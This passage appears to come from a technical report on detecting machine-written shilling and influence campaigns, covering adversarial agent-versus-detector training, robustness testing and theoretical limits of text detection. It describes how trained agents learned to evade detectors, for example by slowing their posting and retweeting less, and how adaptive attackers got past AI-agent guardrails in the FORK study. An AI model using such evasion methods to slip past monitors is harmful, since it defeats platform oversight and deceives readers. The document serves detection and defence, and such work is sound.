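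A change during training doesn't prove that a strategy emerged. Suppose a generator mentions a product inside a question in 2% of its posts before training and 40% afterwards. The builder should first check that neither the instructions nor the fine-tuning examples encourage this, then do a control run with the detector's scores shuffled among the drafts. If such questions stay near 2% in the control run but rise in several independent runs with real scores, the detector's feedback probably caused the change. Finally, the builder can turn the questions into direct recommendations without changing anything else. If the detector catches no more of the posts, the questions weren't helping them evade detection. Even if the strategy passes all these tests, training only made it more common, since it was already in 2% of the posts.

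### IO-AI: ten games on Twitter

The fullest experiment on learned evasion involves state influence campaigns, whose detectors are usually trained on platforms' takedown archives. In *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) tested detectors that use text, patterns of spread or both. The detectors' average macro F1, which is the mean of the F1 for campaign accounts and the F1 for ordinary ones, was 0.84 to 0.92 on the state actor they were trained on and 0.52 to 0.55 on a different actor. Guessing gives about 0.5, because the test sets contain equal numbers of each kind of account. The archived accounts were not reacting to these detectors, so the drop occurred without any new evasion.

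Tian and Rizoiu then built IO-AI to add evasion. They used 20 campaigns that Twitter disclosed between 2018 and 2021, modeled their agents on 12 of them, and held out the other eight for testing. Each agent reads an account's history and chooses the next post's emotion, whether it is an original post or a retweet, and how long to wait, from ten seconds to a day. A language model with fixed weights writes the text.

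The detector reads an account's posts one at a time. After each post, it waits for another, flags the account or passes it as honest. Its reward is 1 for a correct verdict, −1 for flagging an ordinary user and −2 for passing a campaign account. Each wait carries a small penalty so that the detector doesn't delay forever. The ordinary users are real accounts matched to the campaigns by topic and activity.

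Agents start in one of three ways. The cloned start copies the archived behaviour. The engagement start has also learned to prefer posts that a fixed model predicts will attract more reactions, and the evasion start has practised against a fixed detector. Each start plays one game for each of these rewards:

- **Evasion:** 1 if the detector passes the account, and −1 if it flags it.
- **Engagement:** the predicted reactions to each post, rescaled to between −1 and 1.
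- **Both:** half the evasion reward plus half the average engagement.

Under the combined reward, an agent that passes the detector with an average engagement of 0.4 gets 0.7, while a flagged agent gets at most 0. Combining three starting points with three rewards gives nine games, in which agents and detectors take turns training with PPO against pools of opponents. In a tenth game, the cloned agent stays fixed and only the detector learns.

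After the games, every agent plays every detector, and the average rate at which the detectors miss an agent measures how hard it is to catch. A new detector then trains on the agents from easiest to hardest, spending the most training on those it currently misses most. It moves on when it has few enough misses and false alarms or reaches its time limit. The table compares the detector trained this way with other detectors by macro F1.

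| Detector | Training campaigns | Unseen actor | Unseen actor, later period | Cloned-start agents | Engagement-start agents | Evasion-start agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archives only | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| IOHunter | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| All agents, hardest first | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| All agents, random order | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
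| All agents, easiest first | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.78 |

The curriculum detector missed 15% of the adaptive agents, compared with 43% for the detector trained only on archives. It also had a slightly lower false-alarm rate (10% versus 12%), but took longer to flag an account (5.1 steps versus 4.8). A 10% false-alarm rate is still high, because if 1% of accounts were campaign accounts, only about 8% of the accounts the detector flagged would be among them.

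On unseen actors, the detector trained against adaptive agents scores 0.81, a large improvement over 0.62. IOHunter, an existing detector that uses links between accounts and never trained against adaptive agents, scores 0.79. The gap of 0.02 is smaller than the variation between runs, which is about 0.03 for both detectors. For real campaigns, information about the network therefore seems to help about as much as training against adaptive agents.

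The curriculum's lead over IOHunter is larger against the adaptive agents, but it had trained on those same agents, and only the test episodes were new. Tian and Rizoiu's re-attacks are a fairer test. They froze each detector and trained new evasive agents against it for 100 rounds. The table gives the miss rate for the original agents, then for the new ones.

| Frozen detector | Cloned start | Engagement start | Evasion start |
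|---|---|---|---|
| Archives only | 41% → 78% | 28% → 52% | 46% → 81% |
| Evasion-start agents only | 33% → 64% | 24% → 41% | 19% → 31% |
| All agents, random order | 22% → 37% | 17% → 26% | 21% → 34% |
| All agents, easiest first | 15% → 23% | 12% → 18% | 16% → 22% |

The new agents could change only the emotion, type and timing of their posts. They needed just 14 to 41 rounds to evade the archive-trained detector half the time, but never reached that rate against the curriculum detector. This is good evidence that the curriculum detector resists attackers who use these tactics, at least within 100 rounds.

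The improvement varied widely across real campaigns. With the false-alarm rate set at 10%, recall on a 2018 archive from Russia's Internet Research Agency (IRA) rose only from 0.90 to 0.94. On accounts linked to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, it rose from 0.42 to 0.73. Most of the GRU tweets came through Twitter's website rather than a scheduling tool, and only 14% were retweets. Training against varied agents apparently helped most with a campaign that didn't look automated.

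Tian and Rizoiu also tried to predict where a detector would fail. They cloned each group of accounts and measured the distance between groups by how differently their clones would act in the same situations. Detectors tended to transfer worse between more distant groups, with a rank correlation of −0.58 between distance and transfer over 18 pairs. But the archive-trained detector missed the GRU accounts most, even though they were the closest group to the IRA, so a short distance doesn't guarantee that a detector will transfer well.

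Two ablations, experiments that remove or change one part of a system, tested whether the detector, IO-AI, had only learned to recognize the language model's writing. One removed the text features, and the other had the same model rewrite the ordinary users' posts. Neither changed the main results by more than two percentage points, which rules out this most obvious shortcut. IO-AI relies almost entirely on posting behaviour, so it is of little use when the only evidence is the text of one post.

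### Reach against concealment

An operator wants people to see the posts, which can conflict with staying hidden. Tian and Rizoiu measured both relative to the unchanging cloned agent. In each cell below, the first number is the change in survival, in percentage points, and the second is the approximate change in predicted reactions per post. Survival is the estimated share of accounts that a fixed detector hasn't flagged by the end. The calculation leaves out accounts once the detector passes them. The last row adds the reported changes to the evasion results.

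| Reward | Cloned start | Engagement start | Evasion start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | +17, +3 | +25, +19 | +32, +3 |
| Engagement | −11, +6 | +2, +45 | −5, +5 |
| Both | +5, +8 | +13, +40 | +29, +14 |

The evasion-start agent with the evasion reward learned to wait longer and retweet less, much like an ordinary user. The detector took an average of 9.1 steps to decide about it, compared with 3.2 for the unchanging agent. The researchers did not tell the agent to slow down, but timing was one of the few choices they gave it. Agents trained for engagement changed their behavior in the opposite direction, and the choice of reward explained 69% of the variation in survival across 45 runs. This is fairly strong evidence that the agents found their own strategies within the choices available to them.

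Training for engagement taught agents to retweet more often and write more emotional posts. The engagement-start agent eventually retweeted about once a minute, compared with about once every ten minutes for the unchanging agent, and wrote posts that were about twice as emotional. Emotional language can help posts spread. Tian and Rizoiu cite a study of 563,312 tweets on political issues in which each moral-emotional word raised the retweet rate by about 20%. But the archived campaigns were caught behaving the same way, and as agents trained for engagement alone, the fixed detector's performance against them rose from 0.73 to 0.92.

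The survival figures in the table fit the main finding less well than the miss rates do. Survival fell for two of the starts but rose slightly for the engagement start, which had learned the fast, emotional style best. Before the re-attacks, the archive-trained detector missed 28% of engagement-start agents and 41% of cloned ones. Survival ranks these two groups in the opposite order when the reward is evasion, and Tian and Rizoiu caution that it isn't an unbiased measure of evasion.

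The exception is the agent that trained for engagement before the game and for evasion during it. It kept a lead of about 19 predicted reactions per post, and its survival still rose by 25 points. An operator who starts with an audience-pleasing style might therefore learn to evade detection while keeping some of that style, so people who build detectors should include such agents in training.

However, the comparison between starts is uneven because only the cloned-start agents had a penalty that kept them close to the archived behaviour. Without it, they evaded detection 5 to 8 percentage points more often, enough to account for much of their deficit in survival. The penalty can't explain the engagement-start agents' lead in engagement, because the evasion-start agents had no penalty either and gained few reactions. A bigger worry is that the same model both trained the engagement-start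 agents and measured their engagement. They may have learned to write posts that score well with that model but that real readers might not like.

### From state campaigns to commercial shilling

Unlike a state that wants to flood Twitter, a company that wants its supplement mentioned on a forum may need only one convincing post in the right thread, perhaps by a real customer with years of ordinary posting history. IO-AI's detector starts from several posts and usually waits for more, and much of what it learns is about retweeting, which many forums don't have. Its miss and false-alarm rates are therefore poor estimates of how it would perform on commercial shills.

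A commercial version would also need different rewards. IO-AI's rewards have no payload condition, so an agent could succeed partly by behaving like a harmless user. The rewards would also need a better measure of reach than reactions, since a dull post can still be useful to a company if a chatbot repeats its recommendation. In that case, the attacker might lose little by avoiding the fast, emotional style that makes state campaigns easy to catch.

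Large commercial campaigns are more like state ones. *Attentional DoS* (2026), a study of repeated reposting on X, warns that a coordination detector may pick up large amounts of commercial spam alongside or instead of political campaigns. Methods based on repetition and shared timing could therefore catch a firm that runs many accounts. The study also found synchronized activity on time scales from minutes to a day, with a shift toward the slower end, so a detector built for bursts of a few minutes could miss much of it.

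## Testing whether a detector is robust to new attackers

A detector that catches nearly every post from the generator it was trained against may only have learned patterns specific to that generator. TeamCMU's first classifier was nearly perfect on data like its training data but missed most of the advertisements from a new rewriter. A high score can also mean that the generator is weak or keeps writing one kind of post. The score alone can't rule out these explanations, because the test posts come from the same source as the training posts.

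*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) gives an example from computer security, where language models decide which alerts to close as harmless. The researchers kept ten types of attack out of training. They tested the models on 170 alerts about attacks of familiar types, 83 about attacks of the ten missing types, and 159 about harmless activity. Closing an alert about a real attack is a miss, and leaving a harmless alert open is a false alarm.

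| Training | Familiar attacks missed | Unfamiliar attacks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, one pass through the data | 10.6% | 36.1% | 10.7% |
| Fine-tuning, two passes | 2.4% | 13.3% | 11.3% |
| GRPO added, one run | 13.5% | 43.4% | 3.8% |
| GRPO added, another run | 17.6% | 69.9% | 3.8% |

The two GRPO models had the same false-alarm rate, and on familiar attacks they differed by only seven alerts out of 170. On unfamiliar attacks, one missed 43% and the other 70%. Someone who tested them only on familiar attacks would have missed this difference and judged them about equally good.

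### Fix the false-alarm rate first

Detectors' miss rates can be compared only when their false-alarm rates are the same. Orenstein and Birman asked language models to spot posts that another model had rewritten to get past a bot detector. Without examples in the prompt, Llama 3 caught 92.6% of one set of rewrites but also flagged 36.5% of the other posts. Mistral caught 6.3% and had no false alarms. These figures don't show which model is better at the task, since Mistral may just have a higher threshold for flagging posts.

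To compare detectors fairly, the tester first picks a false-alarm rate that a forum could tolerate, such as 1%. The tester then sets each detector's threshold so that it flags 1% of a set of honest posts, and compares miss rates at those thresholds. Those honest posts should not appear in the training data or the final test.

Detectors can be set to the same false-alarm rate only if their scores vary. The models in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* output a confidence of 0.9 with every answer, so adjusting the threshold could not have equalized their false-alarm rates. When the detector is a language model, the probability it assigns to "yes" is often a more useful score than the confidence it writes in its answer.

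Measuring a low false-alarm rate also takes many honest posts. If a detector flags 10 of 1,000 honest posts, its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be from 0.5% to 1.8%.

### Six tests, in order

Each test takes away something the detector may have relied on. It helps to change one thing at a time. If the product, forum and generator are all new and the detector fails, the builder can't tell what to fix.

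| Test | What stays the same | What the detector may have learned if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unseen generator | Products and forum | One model's phrasing |
| 2. Unseen product or topic | Generator and forum | Brand names, or the vocabulary of one market |
| 3. Unseen platform | Generator and type of product | The habits of one community |
| 4. Human-written shills | Products and forum | Signs of machine writing |
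| 5. Honest promotional posts | Products and forum | To treat enthusiasm as guilt |
| 6. Fresh attacker | Products, forum and the frozen detector | Only the tricks its old opponents used |

**Unseen generator.** The new generator should come from a different family of models and work from different instructions. Its settings also matter. In *LLM Detectors Still Fall Short of Real World*, Da Silva Gameiro, Kucharavy and Dolamic (2024) found that a trivial change to the generator's settings defeated the detectors that needed no training. They tested short news-like posts of the kind a moderately sophisticated attacker might produce. Repeated rewriting can also weaken detectors. In *MPCG* (2025), a language model retold false claims over several rounds in the voices of different personas, and common misinformation detectors lost up to 49.7% of their macro F1.

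**Unseen product or topic.** All posts about a given product should go in either the training data or the test data, not both, as in the Webis dataset. A harder test leaves a whole market out of the training data, for example by training on supplements and banking and testing on cryptocurrency.

A test on an **unseen platform** needs new honest posts as well as new shill posts. Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues trained a detector that stayed effective across generators, but it had overfitted the human texts in its training data. A detector like that could wrongly flag honest posts on a new forum even if the attackers hadn't changed.

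The tester should report results on the new forum at two thresholds. The old threshold shows what moderators would see on the first day. A threshold reset on honest posts from the new forum shows how well the detector can still separate shill posts from honest ones. For example, the old threshold might miss 10% of shills on the new forum but flag 8% of honest posts, and resetting it to a 1% false-alarm rate might raise the miss rate to 45%. A paper that reported only the 10% miss rate would make the detector look successful on the new forum. Even on the same platform, a new operator can cause a large drop in performance, as IO-AI's results on unseen state actors showed.

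**Human-written shills** are the hardest posts to obtain. *CHASM* has real ones, but its annotators had to infer the hidden interest. A builder can also pay people to write recommendations for a closed test without publishing them. The labels are then certain, but the writers are only imitating shills, so it makes sense to use both sources. If the detector misses far more human-written shills than machine-written ones about the same products, it is probably relying on signs of machine writing. The same is probably true if it flags honest posts more often after a chatbot has tidied them.

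For honest promotional posts, the main result is the false-alarm rate, and an average over all honest posts can hide a high one. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a detector would wrongly flag about 44 of the 4,380 honest posts in *CHASM*. If all 44 were among the 1,127 posts by people who were simply sharing a product, the rate for those posts would be almost 4%. On a forum where such posts make up 5% of the honest ones, it could be as high as 20% with the same 1% overall rate.

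### The fresh attacker

For the last test, the builder freezes the detector and trains a new generator against it that wasn't used in the original training. The re-attacks on IO-AI tested detectors this way and raised the miss rate of even the best one.

The result of a robustness test depends on how often the attacker can query the detector. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) compared several attacks on misinformation classifiers. Its own method, TREPAT, was clearly the best with 10 to 100 queries per text, which the paper says is the range of typical daily limits on social media sites. BeamAttack, which assumes unlimited queries, had an advantage only at 250 queries. A tester who ran just one of these attacks could therefore underestimate how vulnerable the detector is at some query limits.

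A detector's miss rate also depends on how many rounds the attacker has to revise its text. *EvoHarmBench* (2026) tested content moderation systems with an attacker that kept revising its text in response to their verdicts. The attacker's success usually rose quickly in the first few rounds and then levelled off, which a one-shot test can't show. Plotting the miss rate against the number of rounds is therefore better than reporting a single figure. If the curve is still rising when the test ends, the last value is only a lower bound on what this attacker could do.

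A detector can also have a low miss rate because the attacker is weak. In an experiment with 46 attack cases, *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* had a language model add text to the parts of a security record that an attacker controls. The model saw only the verdicts and had at most eight tries per case. More than 80% of its attempts made the defending model call the case malicious. A builder can check the attacker's strength by first running it against an old, weak detector. If the attacker can't beat that one, its failure against the new detector is little evidence that the new detector is robust. The attacker should also do better than best-of-N with the same number of queries.

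The payload check from training applies here too, though even human checkers sometimes disagree. In the comparison of attacks on misinformation classifiers, annotators judged which of two rewrites better kept the original meaning. When both made a clear choice, they agreed 75% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

### How to read cross-play

Cross-play tests every saved generator against every saved detector. The miss rates below are invented for illustration. Each detector has just trained on posts by the generator with the same number, and all three detectors have a false-alarm rate of 1%.

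| Miss rate (illustrative) | Detector 1 | Detector 2 | Detector 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator 1 | 10% | 15% | 45% |
| Generator 2 | 55% | 12% | 20% |
| Generator 3 | 70% | 50% | 10% |

The diagonal from top left to bottom right pairs each detector with the attacker it was trained against. The miss rates there are 10%, 12% and 10%, so someone who looked only at the diagonal would think all three detectors were good.

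Each column shows how one detector does against every generator. Detector 3 misses only 10% of the newest generator's posts but 45% of the first one's. It no longer catches those older posts reliably, so an attacker who still had Generator 1 could go back to using it. Detector 2 has the opposite weakness and misses 50% of Generator 3's posts. Their column averages are almost equal, about 26% for Detector 2 and 25% for Detector 3, so an average alone would hide the difference.

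Each row shows how often each detector misses one generator's posts. Along the top row, the miss rate rises from 10% to 45% as later detectors forget the oldest attack. Along the bottom row, it falls from 70% to 10% as detectors improve against the newest one. The cells just below the diagonal show what happens when the attacker moves next, as a real one would after a detector goes into use. Generator 2 gets 55% of its posts past Detector 1, and Generator 3 gets 50% past Detector 2.

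Based on the table, a forum could lower its worst-case miss rate to 30%, below that of any of the three detectors alone, by picking Detector 2 or Detector 3 at random for each post. The expected miss rates would be 30%, 16% and 30%, and the false-alarm rate would stay at 1%. Retraining Detector 3 with old posts might do better still.

Cross-play can't replace testing against a new attacker, because every generator in the table comes from the same training run and they may all fail to exploit the same weakness. Averages also depend on which versions the builder saved. Ten nearly identical weak generators would make every detector's average look good, which is a reason to report the worst case in each column.

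### FORK's cross-play

*FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, November 2026) reports a real cross-play, but for a different task, guarding AI agents. The detector is a guardrail, a language model that approves or rejects each action an agent proposes. The attacker can alter the messages and data that reach the agent, and it reads every refusal. Neither side's weights change. Instead, a language model revises the written lessons that one side follows after each round.

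After four updates to each side, the researchers ran every attacker against every guardrail on the 65 pairs of tasks used in training. Each pair consists of a legitimate task and a harmful goal in the same setting.

On average across the attackers, attacks succeeded 51.0% of the time against the first guardrail, 36.5% after one update and 32.7% after two. After that, the average stayed between 32.7% and 37.5%, so the last two updates brought no overall improvement. The share of legitimate tasks completed without an attacker present stayed between 81.5% and 85.6%, so the drop in successful attacks didn't come simply from the guardrail rejecting more.

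These figures are in-sample, so they don't show how the guardrail would do on new tasks. They are also coarse, because a single pair changes a figure by about 1.5 percentage points. Each new attacker did better than the previous one against the then-current guardrail, by 1.6, 4.7 and 1.6 points, but each 1.6-point gain amounts to only one pair.

No attacker was the best against every guardrail. The third updated attacker was the most effective against the first three guardrails, while the second and fourth were the most effective against the last two. Man and colleagues kept the guardrail produced by the second update because it had the lowest average and the lowest worst case, 35.9%. Automatically choosing the newest version would have given them a slightly worse guardrail.

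The researchers then tested that guardrail on 474 scenarios it had not trained on, with a different model as the attacker. With the same agent and guardrail models as in training, attacks succeeded 31.1% of the time, compared with 95.0% without a guardrail. Attacks succeeded 36.2% of the time against a version trained only against the latest opponent, without the pool of older ones. The comparison between the two versions is based on one training run of each.

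The same study shows that a fixed set of attacks can make a detector look more robust than it is. TS-Guard, an existing guardrail, let through 5.3% of attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark with fixed attacks, and 54.6% in the new scenarios, where the attacker adapts. But the new scenarios also gave the attacker five attempts instead of one and let it change the user's message, so adaptation probably explains only part of the gap.

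The feedback an attacker sees also affects how often it succeeds. A guardrail with no learned lessons let through 39.3% of attacks when it explained its refusals and 30.3% when it gave a fixed message instead. A test of a shill detector should therefore specify whether the attacker sees a score, a verdict or a reason. Man and colleagues didn't train a new attacker against the finished guardrail, and they acknowledge that such an attacker might find other failures.

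### From imitated users to real bots

In a June 2026 study, Trokhymovych and colleagues tested detectors of machine-written posts first on a dataset they built and then on real bots. They began with 73,521 messages by 6,326 real users in 36 Reddit and Telegram channels, in 17 languages. A language model wrote a description of each user from up to ten earlier conversations. Two other models, with 8 billion and 235 billion parameters, then each wrote a reply the user might have posted at the same point in the thread, once from the description alone and once with five of the user's similar threads added as examples. After filtering, the researchers had 263,594 pairs of real and generated messages.

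The paper calls this method adversarial, but the generators received no feedback from a detector. The labels are also unrelated to promotion.

The researchers compared nine detectors: three that need no training, two trained on other people's datasets, and four trained on the new imitations. The table gives their AUCs on held-out imitations and on Fox8-23, a Twitter dataset of bots that inadvertently revealed they were bots. The last column uses each detector's average score across all of an account's messages.

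| Detector | Training data | Imitations, single posts | Fox8-23, single posts | Fox8-23, accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GECScore | None | 0.646 | 0.593 | 0.811 |
| Binoculars | None | 0.665 | 0.550 | 0.688 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | None | 0.681 | 0.543 | 0.672 |
| OSM-Det | AIGTBench | 0.603 | 0.620 | 0.861 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | MultiSocial | 0.700 | 0.582 | 0.744 |
| Linguistic features | Imitations | 0.858 | 0.602 | 0.907 |
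| mBERT | Imitations | 0.961 | 0.720 | 0.989 |
| Gemma 3 | Imitations | 0.964 | 0.722 | 0.941 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | Imitations | 0.969 | 0.714 | 0.972 |

The best detector on the imitations had an AUC of 0.969, but no detector exceeded 0.722 on single posts from the real bots in Fox8-23. The held-out imitations were a mild test because they came from new users but the same channels and generators as the training data. Detectors trained on other datasets also did worse on the real bots. OSM-Det fell from 0.999 on data like its own to 0.620, and the MultiSocial detector fell from 0.974 to 0.582. Training on imitations of real users therefore improved AUC on real bots by about 0.1 over the best alternative.

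Fox8-23 changes the platform, the generators and the human users at once, so its results can't show which change lowered performance. Its labels may also make the single-post results look worse than they should, because they apply to whole accounts and a bot may have posted some text that no model wrote. However, Trokhymovych and colleagues point out that these bots predate the current quality of AI writing, so more advanced ones might be much harder to detect.

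Even on the researchers' own data, the best detector did worse on some kinds of messages than its overall AUC suggests. Its AUC was 0.920 on messages of up to 50 characters, compared with 0.990 on those over 150. It fell from 0.986 to 0.953 when the generator had the earlier threads as well as a description of the user. In Chinese it was only 0.733. Messages from the larger generator were harder to detect than those from the smaller one, and both generators are weaker than today's leading models.

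### Why averaging over posts helps

The mBERT detector's AUC on whole accounts in Fox8-23 rose from 0.720 to 0.989. It was already about 0.97 with 20 messages per account.

To see why, suppose that the scores of human and machine posts form two bell curves of equal width. An AUC of 0.72 means that their centres are only about 0.82 standard deviations apart, so they overlap heavily. Averaging *n* independent posts leaves the centres where they are but divides the width of each curve by √*n*. If *d* is the original gap in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the AUC becomes

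Φ(*d*√*n* / √2).

For 20 posts, this formula gives more than 0.99. The measured value is 0.97, which the formula gives for about ten posts. Posts by the same account resemble one another, so a detector tends to repeat its mistakes, and averaging can't remove a mistake that affects every post. Someone who always writes like a chatbot will get a high score however many posts the detector reads. This may be why three detectors with nearly the same AUC on single posts range from 0.941 to 0.989 on accounts.

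Averaging also assumes that most of an account's posts contain the signal the detector uses. That is plausible for a bot, but a paid customer might publish one shill post among 19 honest ones. The average then contains a twentieth of the signal, while the noise shrinks only by a factor of √20, or about 4.5. Under the same assumptions, a detector with an AUC of 0.72 on single posts would fall to about 0.55 on such accounts, close to chance. Scoring these accounts by their most suspicious post would make more sense than averaging, with a higher threshold for accounts that post a lot.

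### A checklist for papers that claim a robust detector

- Do the miss rates share a fixed false-alarm rate? If the paper gives only accuracy or F1, a better score may just reflect a different threshold.
- Which honest posts did the researchers use to measure false alarms? The set should include enthusiastic customers and people who use a chatbot to tidy their writing.
- What is new in the test data? New posts from the same generator, about the same products, are the easiest case.
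- Did people write any of the shill posts?
- What does "adversarial" mean in this paper? It can refer to imitation, to a fixed set of tricks or to an attacker that learns from the detector.
- Did anyone train a new attacker against the finished detector? The paper should give the number of queries, the feedback the attacker received and whether its success was still rising at the end.
- Did every evasion that counted still carry the payload?
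- Does the cross-play cover every pair, including the oldest generators, and does it use data that neither side trained on?
- Do the scores refer to posts or to accounts? For accounts, check how many posts each one had and how many of them were shill posts.
- How many times did the researchers repeat the training? A lead of two points means little if two runs of the same method differ by three.

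## Using a detector on a platform, and the limits of text

A detector that does well in all these tests can still be wrong about most of the posts it flags, because nearly every post on a real forum is honest. Suppose 1% of 100,000 posts are shill posts, and the detector has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. The second row shows what happens if attackers learn to cut its recall to 50%.

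| Recall | Shill posts flagged, of 1,000 | Honest posts flagged, of 99,000 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 900 | 1,980 | 31% |
| 50% | 500 | 1,980 | 20% |

The number of flags falls only from 2,880 to 2,480. Moderators who watch the length of their queue might not notice the attack, even though the number of shill posts that get through rises from 100 to 500.

Precision also depends on where the detector runs, because shill posts are more common in some places than in others. A forum could raise precision by running its detector only in threads where people ask what to buy. If 10% of the posts there were shills, the detector in the first row would have a precision of 83%. But honest people recommend products in those threads too, so the false-alarm rate would probably be higher. If that rate were 10%, precision would be 50%.

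A detector's score can overstate the probability that a post is a shill when shills are rarer on the platform than in the training data. Suppose the detector learned from equal numbers of shill and honest posts, and its scores are accurate for that mix. A score of 0.98 then means odds of 49 to 1 that the post is a shill. On a forum where honest posts outnumber shills 99 to 1, the same score means odds of 49 to 99, or a probability of 33%.

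### Choosing what to do with a flag

A platform can remove a flagged post, label it, show it to fewer people or send it to a human reviewer. If acting against an honest post does *k* times as much harm as leaving a shill post alone, the platform should act only when the post's probability of being a shill exceeds *k*/(*k* + 1). The platform therefore needs to be more certain before taking actions that do more harm to honest authors.

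Removal needs the most certainty. If *k* is 19, the probability that a post is a shill has to exceed 95%. For 95% of flagged posts to be shills, a detector that catches 900 shills could wrongly flag only 47 of the 99,000 honest posts, about a fortieth as many as in the example. Even then, some flagged posts could fall below 95%, because posts just above the detector's threshold are less likely to be shills than those far above it.

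A platform that adds a public label such as "undisclosed advertisement" leaves the post up but accuses its author of deceit. In the example, 1,980 honest posts would get such a label. Privately asking the author about any connection to the seller would do less harm, although a shill can lie in reply.

Down-ranking a post is easy to reverse, but the author may never learn of it and so have no chance to appeal. A chatbot might also still pick up the post, even if few people see it.

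**Human review** takes time, because reviewers would read 3.2 posts for every shill in the queue, or 5 after the attack. Reviewers also make mistakes: in *CHASM*, a single annotator was right 78% of the time and the three-person procedure 94%. If reviewers were equally accurate on shill and honest posts, a single reviewer would raise the precision of the flags from 31% to 62%, and the three-person procedure would raise it to 88%. These figures are probably optimistic, because flagged posts are harder to judge than average ones.

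Review can also come too late. A marketer told Bloomberg that ChatGPT had cited some of her agency's posts within a day after they were created. At 31% precision, it seems reasonable to down-rank flagged posts briefly while they await review, and to remove posts automatically only at a much higher threshold.

### A ceiling on what text can show

Training can't teach a detector to tell two kinds of text apart if their distributions are identical. Total variation distance (TV) measures how much two distributions differ, and is the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to any one set of texts. If 70% of shill posts and 50% of honest posts fall into some set, and no other set gives a larger gap, TV is 0.2. TV ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no texts in common.

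Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that for any detector,

AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

The texts that a detector flags form a set, so its recall can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most TV. Plotted against the false-alarm rate, the highest possible recall starts at TV, rises in a straight line with a slope of 1, and stays flat once it reaches 1. The region above this line is a triangle with two perpendicular sides of length 1 − TV, so the area below the line is 1 − (1 − TV)²/2, which is the bound.

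At a TV of 0.2, the AUC can't exceed 0.68. If the false-alarm rate is 2%, recall can't exceed 22%, so the detector in the example would catch at most 220 shills, with a precision of at most 10%. A recall of 90% at that false-alarm rate requires a TV of at least 0.88.

A detector may be unable to meet strict requirements even when the two kinds of text hardly overlap. Sadasivan and colleagues point out that at a total variation distance (TV) of 0.89, no detector can have a recall above 90% with a false-alarm rate below 1%. The AUC at that distance can still be as high as 0.994, where 1 is perfect.

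A detector with a low ceiling can still be useful. At a TV of 0.2, it could catch 20% of shill posts with no false alarms if one shill post in five contained something no honest user would write. Careless sellers may well leave such evidence.

Sadasivan and colleagues also argue that detection will get harder as language models improve, because TV will fall. They call this an assumption, and their evidence for it is limited. They estimated the TV between human web text and the output of four GPT-2 models of increasing size, and found that it fell as the models grew. To make the estimate feasible, they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and replaced each token (a word or part of a word) with its group. This discards most of the information in a text, so the true TV could be much larger and might not follow the same trend.

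### What more posts can add

The bound applies to whatever the detector reads, which could be a whole account instead of one post. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) made this argument in reply to the first paper. If a detector has *n* independent posts from the same source, the total variation distance (TV) between human-written and machine-written collections approaches 1 exponentially fast as *n* grows, as long as the TV for a single post isn't 0. The number of posts needed for a given AUC grows roughly in proportion to 1/TV², where TV is the single-post distance, so halving that distance quadruples the number of posts needed.

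Suppose some habit of wording appears in 60% of a shill account's posts and 40% of an honest account's, which gives a total variation distance (TV) of 0.2. A detector flags any account where the habit appears in more than half of the posts. With one post per account, it makes the wrong decision 40% of the time. With 25 posts the error rate falls to 15%, and with 101 posts to 2%.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested the idea on human passages and GPT-2's continuations of them. When they gave a simple classifier two texts from the same source instead of one, its AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.97. The earlier bell-curve formula for averaging posts predicts only about 0.81, so pairing the texts may have helped in some way besides supplying more evidence.

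The assumption that posts are independent often fails, because people write about the same things in the same way. A second theorem by Chakraborty and colleagues allows for this by sorting posts into groups, such as topics, and letting posts within a group depend on one another. Detection is still possible but takes more posts, and the number of extra posts grows with the size of the groups and the strength of the dependence.

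For shilling, a bigger difficulty is that most of a paid customer's posts may be honest. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) gives an error bound for detecting machine text when a share *α* of it is human-like. The exponent in the bound is multiplied by (1 − *α*)². Applied to accounts, this bound implies that a detector needs four times as many posts if half are honest, and 400 times as many if 95% are, as it would if none were. The bound is for a detector that counts suspicious texts across the whole collection, so one that looks for the single most suspicious post might do better.

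Later work also questions whether the two distributions are known. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) points out that both 2023 results assume they are, and that a teacher with one essay from an unfamiliar student has a harder problem. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) adds that human writing has no single distribution. Schnell describes a 2023 test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers. After ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary, the average fell to 11.6%. Those detectors are old, and researchers who built one for graduate-admission essays found no such bias. Still, a forum should measure false alarms separately for groups such as second-language writers, because an acceptable average could hide a very high rate for one group.

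### A fan and a paid fan

Sadasivan and colleagues' bound holds for any two distributions, so what it implies for shilling depends on which two the builder compares. In the earlier example of a brand that only 2% of honest posts recommend, the payload makes the TV between shill and honest posts at least 0.98.

But a moderator usually has to tell paid recommendations from unpaid ones. If the two have the same distribution, the total variation distance (TV) between them is 0, and reading more posts doesn't increase it. Shills may reveal themselves by recommending the brand too often or in the wrong threads, but a patient shill can avoid both.

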